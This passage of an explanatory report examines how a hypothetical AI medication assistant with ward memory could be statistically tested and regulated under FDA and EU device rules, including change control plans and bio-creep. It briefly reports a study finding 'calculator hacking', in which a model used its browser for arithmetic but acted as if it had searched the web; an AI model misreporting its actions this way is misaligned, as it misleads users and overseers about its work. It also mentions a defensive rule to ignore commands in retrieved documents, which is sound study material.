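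Classes of memories are hard to define because memories in the same class would have to affect the answers in roughly the same way, and someone would have to show that they do. The note about rounding doses down is harmless for most kidney patients but dangerous for a patient with healthy kidneys, and a class called "dosing preferences" would hide that difference.

### Many tests on one memory

A provider might instead let one ward's memory grow for a few months and then run all 2,000 tests on it. The results would not be independent, because the same notes influence every answer. If the 20% of harmful states in the example are 20% of ward memories, there is an 80% chance that the chosen memory is sound. In that case, the assistant fails about ten tests and has a 79% chance of passing certification. The provider would therefore certify a system with a true failure rate of 1.6% about 63% of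 the time, although the procedure is meant to limit such mistakes to 5%. Spreading the same 2,000 tests over 20 separately grown memories cuts the chance to about 3%.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For $n$ tests in groups of $m$ that share a memory, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between memories. (It is unrelated to the $\rho$ for untested regions.) In the assistant's case it is about 0.03. Even this small value makes 2,000 tests on 20 memories equivalent to only about 495 independent tests, and 2,000 tests on a single memory equivalent to about 32. Running more tests on the same memory soon stops helping, because no memory can count for more than $1/\rho$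 independent tests, or about 33 here.

Correlations in practice can be much larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Those answers shared a prompt rather than a memory, but the calculation is the same. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five answers per prompt, but the card did not give the number of harmful answers, so readers cannot work out how often a user would have received one.

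Kaur also warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the exact formula for the upper limit, which assumes a whole number of independent tests. A better method models the variation between groups directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets each memory have its own failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a conservative bound that holds without independence, though the tests still have to resemble real operation.

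Older safety engineering usually avoided the problem by resetting the software. Bishop and Povyakalo note that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, requires independent test runs. Nuclear protection software can meet this requirement because operators normally reset it after each reactor shutdown, so it starts from the same state each time. At the Sizewell B power station in England, 5,000 simulated emergencies supported a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Resetting the medication assistant before every test would also make the runs independent, but the provider would then be testing only the fresh system.

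Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, describe this conflict in a telephone switch. The switch holds so much information about lines, calls and bills that the easiest way to reach a realistic state is to run it for a while, but then successive test calls affect one another. Testers can sometimes treat calls that are far apart as independent, because most effects of a call fade quickly, but Strigini and Littlewood insist that testers need facts to support this assumption. The assumption would be a poor one for the assistant, whose notes are meant to let one conversation influence another months later.

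### Sampling realistic used states

The most promising answer is to test the system in states copied from real use. If the provider drew 2,000 sessions at random from many wards, copied the memory from each and tested the assistant with it, about 400 of the copies would contain the harmful notes. The assistant would fail around 32 tests and almost certainly be refused a certificate. This removes the error for the states that exist on the day of sampling.

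OpenAI has tried a version of the idea. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

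When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories. Predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. This happened 21 times as often as predicted.

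Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect a software mismatch that they have since fixed. Tools that depend on outside state are a harder problem. For internal coding work, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could also consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time and records of past tool calls, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital would need something similar for its laboratory system, because the right answer about a dose depends on what the laboratory tool returned that day.

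Very rare failures are hard to find by sampling. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also reveal little about abilities that only the new model has.

The result of a test on copied states also depends on how long the system had been in use when they were copied. Suppose that each week 2% of sound ward memories pick up a harmful note, and staff clean up 8% of the affected ones. The affected share rises towards 20%, the level at which staff clean up as many memories each week as become affected. After four weeks it is only about 7%, and the overall failure rate is 0.88%. Even a perfect sample taken then would show a failure rate below the threshold, although the rate would cross it in the sixth week.

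### When the system shapes its own later states

Changing the system creates a bigger difficulty, because the old system helped to create the states in the sample. For example, a new version of the assistant might fail only 0.2% of the time with sound memories and 2% of the time with harmful ones. Tested on states copied from the old version, 20% of them harmful, it fails 0.56% of the time and would probably pass. But the new version also saves suggestions from staff more readily, so each week 8% of sound memories pick up a harmful note. Half the memories end up affected, and the real failure rate is 1.1%, which is over the 1% limit even though the new version is better than the old one in every state the provider tested.

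Strigini and Littlewood saw the same weakness in testing new industrial control software on recordings from an old system, since the new software would have taken the plant through different states. Fixed histories can also inflate a system's score. *CONFETTI* (2025) tests how well models call software functions during conversations, and it gives the model a correct history at every turn. The paper warns that a model can pick up patterns from those correct turns and score higher on later ones than it would with its own replies.

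*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The researchers took 2,973 finished conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller sample, padding the replacement text to the original length made almost no difference, so shorter context does not explain the gain.

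The effect was larger in some conversations than the average suggests. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse than when it received the full task in one message, replacing at least one of the model's replies improved the result. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, so each conversation had several chances to improve, and most individual replacements changed nothing. They also kept the users' messages fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure how the replies affected what people wrote next. That effect could be important on a hospital ward, where a nurse who gets a quick, convenient answer may ask for more of the same, and the assistant may save the request as a preference.

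Statisticians study such feedback as performative prediction, where using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) gives the example of loan applicants who adapt to a bank's earlier scoring systems as well as its current one. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes that would have happened without the model. Both kinds of change affect the medication assistant, because its answers influence the ward notes and guideline publishers issue new editions regardless of what it does. deVadoss lists this feedback among the problems that the conformance claim leaves open, because the certified system's own behaviour can move the mix in use away from the declared mix.

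A provider can better approximate a used system by letting the new version build up its own memory before the test, with simulated staff or a stream of old messages. The states then come from the version being tested, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated staff react to its answers, and old messages do not react at all. No real ward has worked with the new version before release, so the provider cannot check the simulated states against those that arise in real use.

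## How do medical device regulators decide that a software change needs a new review?

Under medical device rules, the manufacturer (device law's name for the provider) compares each software change with a written threshold. It sends changes above the threshold to the regulator or notified body and records the rest in its own files. This system rests on an assumption, stated in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The system works much less well for a ward memory that grows by itself than for changes that someone decides to make.

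### The US threshold

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Once the device is on sale, federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) before any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and before any major change in its intended use.

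The word "could" makes the rule strict. Under FDA's non-binding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer that finds a significant effect possible must submit a new 510(k), even if the changed device then passes every test. A change meant to reduce a known risk will probably need one too, because significant improvements count as well. The guidance sets out a sequence of questions, with invented examples.

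| Question | If yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Document it | Removing a security vulnerability |
| Does it only return the device to its last cleared specification? | Document it | Fixing software that cut off specimen numbers at a "%" sign |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) | Adding a calculated measure to a brain monitor, which could mislead a doctor if it were wrong |
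| Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) | Splitting an infusion pump's blockage alarm into two |
| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | Revising how an intensive care monitor detects abnormal heart rhythms |

If every answer is no, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and releases the change. Two examples about a surgical robot show how much depends on the specification. The robot stops when its position sensors disagree, and the manufacturer wants fewer false stops. Letting the instrument's tip move further before the robot stops requires a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer's own analysis found the wider limit safe. If the manufacturer instead improves the calculation and keeps the old limit, the answer to the question about safeguards is no, and only the last question,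 about clinical performance, remains.

Failure rates play only a small part in these decisions. The guidance treats software failures as systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same fault, and says traditional statistics cannot estimate their probability. When nobody can estimate the overall chance of harm, the manufacturer judges a risk by its severity alone. This approach makes less sense for the medication assistant, because it picks its words partly at random and its certificate is based on a measured failure rate.

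After each change, the manufacturer must compare the modified device with the most recently cleared device, not with the previous version. Several small changes can therefore require a new submission together, even if none would alone.

Changes that don't need a new review still go through the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer has to review, test, approve and document every design change, even one it calls a "tweak", and show the records to an FDA inspector on request. The FDA considers this enough for many changes. A regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485 has since replaced the quality rules cited in the guidance. A notice in the companion guide, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), describes the two sets of requirements as substantially similar.

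High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence. Changes that affect their safety or effectiveness generally require a supplement to that approval. FDA's *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) sorts submissions mainly by the data needed to show that the changed device is still safe and effective:

- A device with new clinical effects may need a whole new application.
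- A new patient population usually requires a panel-track supplement.
- Design and software modifications often go into a 180-day supplement.
- Minor changes, such as a correction for battery failures, can go into a real-time supplement.
- Changes to manufacturing methods may need only a 30-day notice.

Smaller changes go into a periodic report, and the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* exempts trivial ones, such as a new label colour. Manufacturers asked for a flowchart covering every case, but the FDA replied that high-risk devices were too varied for one.

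The medication assistant would probably count as a moderate-risk device and need 510(k) clearance. Both the assistant and its clearance are hypothetical. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026.

### The European threshold

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) contains a comparable list of software changes for the EU. The guidance, endorsed by representatives of the member states, is not binding and applies only to "legacy" devices, those approved under the directives that the current Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type, if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. A manufacturer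 that makes such a change must have the changed device certified under the MDR before selling it.

Under the guidance's flowchart, a software change is significant if it does any of the following:

- introduces a new operating system or component, or changes one in a major way;
- alters the architecture, the database structure or an algorithm;
- replaces a required user input with an automatic control loop;
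- adds a user interface, a medical feature, a connection to other systems or a new way of presenting data;
- worsens the balance of benefit and risk.

The flowchart is stricter than the accompanying text, which exempts some algorithm changes that do not alter diagnosis or treatment. Bug fixes and security updates normally do not count as significant changes.

The EU guidance is more lenient than the FDA's towards safety fixes. A corrective action that a national authority has assessed and accepted does not count as a significant change, whereas in the US a change meant to reduce a known risk will probably need a new 510(k). The EU guidance governs a transition period, and a stricter rule could have discouraged manufacturers from repairing older devices.

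Presenting medical data in a new unit counts as a significant change. If the assistant were a legacy device and its provider switched the displayed creatinine values from milligrams to micromoles, the provider would need a new certificate. The hospital laboratory could make the same switch in the data it sends to the assistant without triggering the manufacturer's test.

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change to an approved product that may affect safety or performance, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a new assessment or only an addendum to its certificate. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the professional society for regulatory affairs, adds that manufacturers must submit plans for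 such changes in advance for approval.

The rules are less clear for devices that keep learning. RAPS concludes that a device may change while in use within a "pre-defined change envelope" if the original assessment covered it. A device that detects one form of dementia and learns to detect another has a new intended purpose, so it needs a new assessment.

Hogan Lovells is more doubtful, because the MDR has no exemption for learning devices and requires software to ensure "repeatability". If that means identical outputs under identical conditions, a learning device cannot comply. On that reading, the medication assistant would fail even before it saved its first note. The AI Act exempts changes planned in advance from a new assessment, and EU advisory bodies recommend exempting them under the MDR too. Their guidance is not binding, and Hogan Lovells questions whether every notified body will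 risk liability by following it. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that manufacturers may respond to this gap by freezing their models.

### Three changes to the medication assistant

The table applies both approaches to three changes. For the EU, it uses the legacy guidance as an analogy, because a new product like the assistant would need a certificate under the MDR.

| Change | US 510(k) test | EU legacy guidance | Author and date |
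|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Document it, if it has no other effect | Not significant, if the balance of benefit and risk does not suffer | The provider, on the release date |
| New guideline document | Depends on what the cleared specification covers | Probably not significant, unless it extends the intended purpose | The publisher or hospital pharmacy, on the upload date |
| Six months of ward memory | No clear answer | Only the question about benefit and risk clearly fits | Many staff and the assistant itself, with no single date |

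A security patch is easy to classify if it fixes a vulnerability in an ordinary software library. A patch to the prompt would be harder. For example, the provider might add a standing instruction to ignore commands hidden in retrieved documents. The instruction is meant to improve security, but it becomes part of the input for every answer and might lead the assistant to disregard a genuine warning in a guideline. The FDA's cybersecurity exemption covers only changes with no other effect, so the provider would have to answer the FDA's remaining questions about whether the change needs a new review.

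It is unclear whether updating the guideline document changes the device at all. The FDA's guidance defines software as electronic instructions that control a device's actions or output. A guideline is not code, but if a new version lowers the maximum dose of a blood thinner, the assistant's advice should change too. If the cleared specification covers advice based on the hospital's current guidelines, the assistant arguably still meets it after the update. If the specification covers only a fixed set of documents, the update could significantly affect a clinical function. The EU flowchart mentions the structure of a database but not its contents, so an ordinary update would probably not need a new review.

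A guideline on doses for newborns would be different if the provider had the assistant assessed only for adults. Using the assistant for newborns would add a patient population, which is a significant change in the EU and probably a major change of intended use in the US. Both tests work here if the right person applies them, but the pharmacist who uploads the guideline may never have heard of them, and the provider may not know about the upload.

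The ward memory fits neither test well. If 20 wards each save ten notes a day, they add more than 36,000 notes in six months. The US regulation describes a device that is "about to" be changed, but nobody was about to make this change. The FDA's questions about cybersecurity and returning to specification concern the purpose of a change, and nobody had a purpose for the accumulated memory as a whole.

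If the provider goes through the questions anyway, it could well answer yes to the one about serious harm, because a note about rounding doses down could leave a patient with healthy kidneys on too little of an essential drug. But the provider would have no stable version to submit, because the assistant's memory differs on every ward and would change again during the review. Comparing the assistant with the last cleared device would reveal the accumulated effect of these changes, but the guidance requires that comparison only when the manufacturer makes a change.

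The provider can reasonably counter that the FDA cleared an assistant that saves notes, so saving notes is ordinary use, just as an infusion pump remembers a patient's settings. On this view the device has not changed, whereas if every note counts as a change, it has changed 36,000 times. The provider's reading is more workable and probably closer to how regulators treat stored data today. However, it means the original review must cover every memory the wards might create, and a provider that tested only empty memories has no evidence about those. In the earlier example, the assistant's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.6% without any change that the provider would have to submit for review.

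The EU question about benefit and risk comes closest to covering this, because it concerns the effect of a change rather than its purpose. But the manufacturer has to identify a change before it can answer the question, and under the MDR it is supposed to submit its plans in advance.

### The argument against regulatory lockdown

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) describe an "update problem", which is whether a regulator should authorise only the submitted version of an algorithm or let it adapt after approval. In the manuscript of the paper, they argue that this choice does not address the main risks, which a locked algorithm also faces. The relationship between patient data and the right answer can change (concept drift), as can the mix of patients (covariate shift), and an unstable model may treat similar patients differently. Babic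 and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on advance plans for algorithm changes. The FDA nevertheless pursued such plans, now called predetermined change control plans, and Congress authorised them in 2022.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medical device regulator. It cites an evaluation in breast cancer screening in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the rate at which women were recalled for further tests, although the AI model had not changed. Someone made the update on a known date, but it changed the scanner, so a test for changes to the AI device would not have caught it.

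In one FDA example, a supplier releases a new version of an oxygen sensor, and the maker of a patient monitor adjusts its software to accept the new version number. The maker does not need a new 510(k), because the sensor's data still meet the same specifications. That decision is sensible for a simple measurement, but an AI model can depend on features of an image that no specification covers.

Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and consequences, with thresholds set in advance. This method could apply to the ward memory because it does not require anyone to have decided on the change. The expert group did not test the method and acknowledges that the causes of drift are still difficult to separate.

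*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) extends its authors' argument in the lockdown paper to people and institutions. It discusses an FDA example in which a manufacturer improves an alarm so that it warns of a patient's decline 15 minutes earlier, with the same accuracy. The new version could still do worse, because staff who see no sign of trouble when the alarm sounds may learn to ignore it. An insurer could also change how a device works in practice by paying only for treatments that the device recommends.

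Gerke and colleagues conclude that a full system approach might require separate approval for each hospital, subject to later re-evaluation. They concede that regulators lack the resources and perhaps the legal powers to do this, and suggest smaller steps such as user training, inspections and monitoring of how people use the device. In Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?*, Troy Tazbaz, then head of digital health at the FDA, raised the related problem of what a regulator should do with a product that causes harm in one hospital system but no trouble in 19 others. The same problem could arise within one hospital if the AI system keeps a separate memory for each ward.

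### The case for locking

Locking an algorithm ensures that doctors use the version that was tested, and it lets investigators examine that same version if a patient is harmed. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the Chinese and Japanese regulators tend to approve locked versions, which gives certainty about the product but gives up some of the benefits of learning.

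Frequent small updates can also make a device gradually worse. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* studies this problem, which is called "bio-creep" by analogy with drug trials that test whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than an old one. If every update to the assistant could add 0.1 percentage points to the previous version's failure rate, six updates could take it from 0.5% to 1.1%. The FDA's comparison with the last cleared device limits this decline, although each new clearance resets the baseline.

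Adaptive machine learning systems also raise an ethical concern. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues ask whether hospitals that use these systems are in effect experimenting on their patients. If so, the hospitals would normally need ethical review and, in many cases, the patients' consent.

Gerke and colleagues point out that reviewing every update, despite its advantages, discourages improvement. Updates cost money, and proposing one also signals that the manufacturer's current product has a weakness. A known fault may therefore remain uncorrected for longer than it would under a looser rule.

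Locking the medication assistant's weights secures few of these advantages. Gerke and colleagues quote the FDA's definition of a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input and "does not change with use". The assistant does change with use unless its memory counts as part of the input, and even then it could give different results for the same input because it chooses its words partly at random. To get the full benefit of locking, the provider would have to freeze the ward notes too and release reviewed additions, perhaps every three months. Each release would have an author and a date, so both regulators' tests would apply. However, a nurse who corrected a mistake in January might see the assistant repeat it until April.

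## Can a regulator approve changes before they are made?

If the medication assistant's provider froze the ward notes and released reviewed additions every three months, each release might still need a new 510(k). A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid these repeated submissions. The manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the listed changes without another submission. This suits a manufacturer that knows what it will change, but the assistant's provider cannot predict what staff will write in the notes.

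### From a 2019 proposal to a federal law

The FDA proposed such plans for AI software in a 2019 discussion paper. A manufacturer would submit a list of anticipated changes and an "algorithm change protocol" for checking that each one was safe. Older FDA policies worked similarly. For example, a manufacturer can generally change a device's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it uses the test method from its cleared submission, as an FDA official explains in FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on plans for all kinds of device.

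In February 2020, the FDA authorised an early plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The section covers every kind of device, with or without AI. It also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later.

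FDA then gave detailed, non-binding advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between this guidance and the April 2023 draft. The draft covered only machine learning, while the final version covers all AI devices. The final version also lets a manufacturer repeat a failed test if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

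In August 2025 the FDA reissued the document as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The new edition seems to differ little in substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes it and describes the same three parts, the same six example devices and the same flowchart on the same page. The FDA also published draft guidance for all kinds of devices in August 2024, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing it among the agency's priorities for 2026.

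### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications. The FDA recommends that it list a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Typical changes are retraining the model on new data to improve its accuracy, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving performance for a subgroup of the original patients. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. For each one, the manufacturer states whether people or software will make it, whether all devices will receive the same version, and how often it expects to make updates.

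The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, statistical tests and pass marks. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
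- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the results.

The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks. It covers each change separately, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The FDA also suggests a table that links every planned change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see which tests cover it.

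These requirements are much narrower than the 2019 proposal might have led manufacturers to expect. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon observed at the time, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device*, that it was in a company's interest to list as many anticipated changes as the FDA allowed. FDA officials now advise manufacturers against listing every change they might make, because a plan that is too broad is hard to review.

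### How one change goes through the plan

Under an authorised plan, the manufacturer handles each change as follows:

1. It checks whether the description of modifications lists the change. If not, the ordinary rules apply, including the 510(k) questions about safety and clinical performance.
2. If the plan lists the change, the manufacturer develops and tests it exactly as the protocol prescribes.
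3. If the new version meets the pass marks, the manufacturer documents the change, informs users as planned and releases it. It submits nothing new to the FDA.
4. If the version fails, the manufacturer looks for the cause. It may repeat the test if the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Otherwise it records the failure and does not release the change.
5. If the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol but still wants to make the change, it will probably need a new submission.

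One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

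The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points, so sensitivity must not fall below 87%. The retrained version detects 896 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89.6%. The lower limit on its true sensitivity, at 95% confidence, is about 88%, so it passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. If it had detected 179 of only 200 test episodes, the measured rate would be almost the same, but the lower limit would be below 87% and the manufacturer could not release the update. A useful plan therefore has to fix the number of test cases as well as the margin.

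In the FDA's other scenario for this device, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability requires a new submission, even though the model is no worse at its original task. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so there is no agreed standard for judging them.

If a manufacturer deviates from a plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". Shipping it between states is then unlawful, and the FDA can pursue a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer does not deviate by leaving out a planned change or by filing a new submission for it instead. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

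### Automatic changes and changes that differ between sites

The FDA will consider plans in which software implements changes without a person reviewing each one. It notes that devices that change this way are more complex, recommends discussing them with the agency early, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what the software may change. Its guidance contains no worked example of an automatic change, so manufacturers get little help in deciding how tight those limits should be.

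Plans may also allow different versions at different hospitals or for individual patients. The manufacturer must then explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe the version in use at each site. In the FDA's example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition at each site. Because the new version meets the plan's limits on treatment outcomes and adverse events, the manufacturer can install it at those sites without a new submission.

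In a variation of the FDA's example, the manufacturer makes the same planned improvement but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, because the approval covers a listed change only if it is tested the way the protocol specifies. This would matter for the medication assistant, since the correct answer to a dosing question can change when a guideline does.

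### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use PCCPs. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. It found plans for only 43 (5.4%), the earliest from the third quarter of 2023, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

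*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share, with plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). More than half of those 28 were in radiology. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. At least one of the studies probably missed some plans or used a different definition. On either count, most AI devices must still go through the ordinary process for every significant change.

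Dabek and colleagues found that both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers could obtain plans, and concluded that the barriers behind the low uptake remain unidentified. One plausible barrier is the paperwork for existing products. Baumhardt points out that a manufacturer cannot add its first plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to its own device. Companies may also prefer to stay flexible, because a plan commits them to methods they chose before seeing the new data.

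The FDA still prefers to manage later changes through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the agency rejected a petition to exempt software that detects abnormalities in medical images from 510(k) review, and reaffirmed this preference.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, updated it under a plan. The retrained version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for any patient subgroup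 it assessed. These checks were possible because the update was a finished piece of software that the manufacturer could test before any hospital used it.

Hospitals cannot always find out what a plan permits. Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found, 90% came with a list of modifications, 83% with a protocol and 72% with an impact assessment. Where there were arrangements for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% on contacting users directly, so a hospital could miss an update to a device it uses.

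### Plans in other countries

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medical device regulator published joint principles for plans that set out changes to a device in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the principles require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles have no legal force of their own, so a British manufacturer can use them to write a good plan but cannot rely on them for an exemption from review.

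Health Canada accepts change plans as part of licence applications for machine-learning devices. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without amending the licence. Japan has had a comparable scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. Once the regulator has confirmed a change plan, the manufacturer notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for approval. This gives the Japanese regulator a clearer picture of which version is in use than its US counterpart has, because US manufacturers generally keep records of planned changes in their own files.

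The EU's proposed reform of medical device law would also introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), much as the AI Act already exempts changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* expects only modest benefits, because a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which makers of innovative AI devices often cannot do. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the AI Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. One notified body could therefore accept a plan that another would find too vague.

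### How approved updates can make a device worse

A plan that allows many updates can lead to bio-creep, in which small permitted losses add up. If each of ten updates may lose two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, a device that starts at 90% can end at 70% without failing a test. If every update must instead stay within two points of the original, sensitivity should never fall below 88%.

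Repeated testing also lets some bad versions through by chance. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, and a manufacturer submits ten such versions with fresh test data each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. This risk is greater for software than for drugs, because software makers can produce new versions quickly, whereas drug companies run few trials.

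Feng, Emerson and Simon compared six approval policies in simulations of a device that sorts patients into two groups. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points in either sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched places with each version. Each step was acceptable, but after two steps the device was 1.25 points worse on both. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better.

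The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
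| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version worked very well in the simulation where versions rose and fell, but it caused bio-creep in the simulation of steady decline, with a loss of about seven points on both measures. Comparing each update with the original prevented most of the steady decline. When versions rose and fell, however, it let the device lose much of what it had gained, because an update clearly worse than the current version could still be better than the original. Either comparison alone would therefore protect against only one kind of decline.

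The two policies with an error budget did well in both simulations. They compare a proposed version with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stop at the first failed comparison. The error budget limits mistakes over a series of updates. In the stricter policy, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds must not exceed 0.2. Each new test uses part of this budget, and the budget recovers when old tests drop out of the window. In the more generous policy, the manufacturer also earns budget by proving that a version is better than its predecessors.

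This protection delays good updates. When the proposed versions improved quickly, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 75.3% under the stricter policy and 77.1% when each update was compared only with the last version. With the device locked, it averaged only 68.2%. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that their two error-budget policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest having experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and letting an automatic policy handle updates in between.

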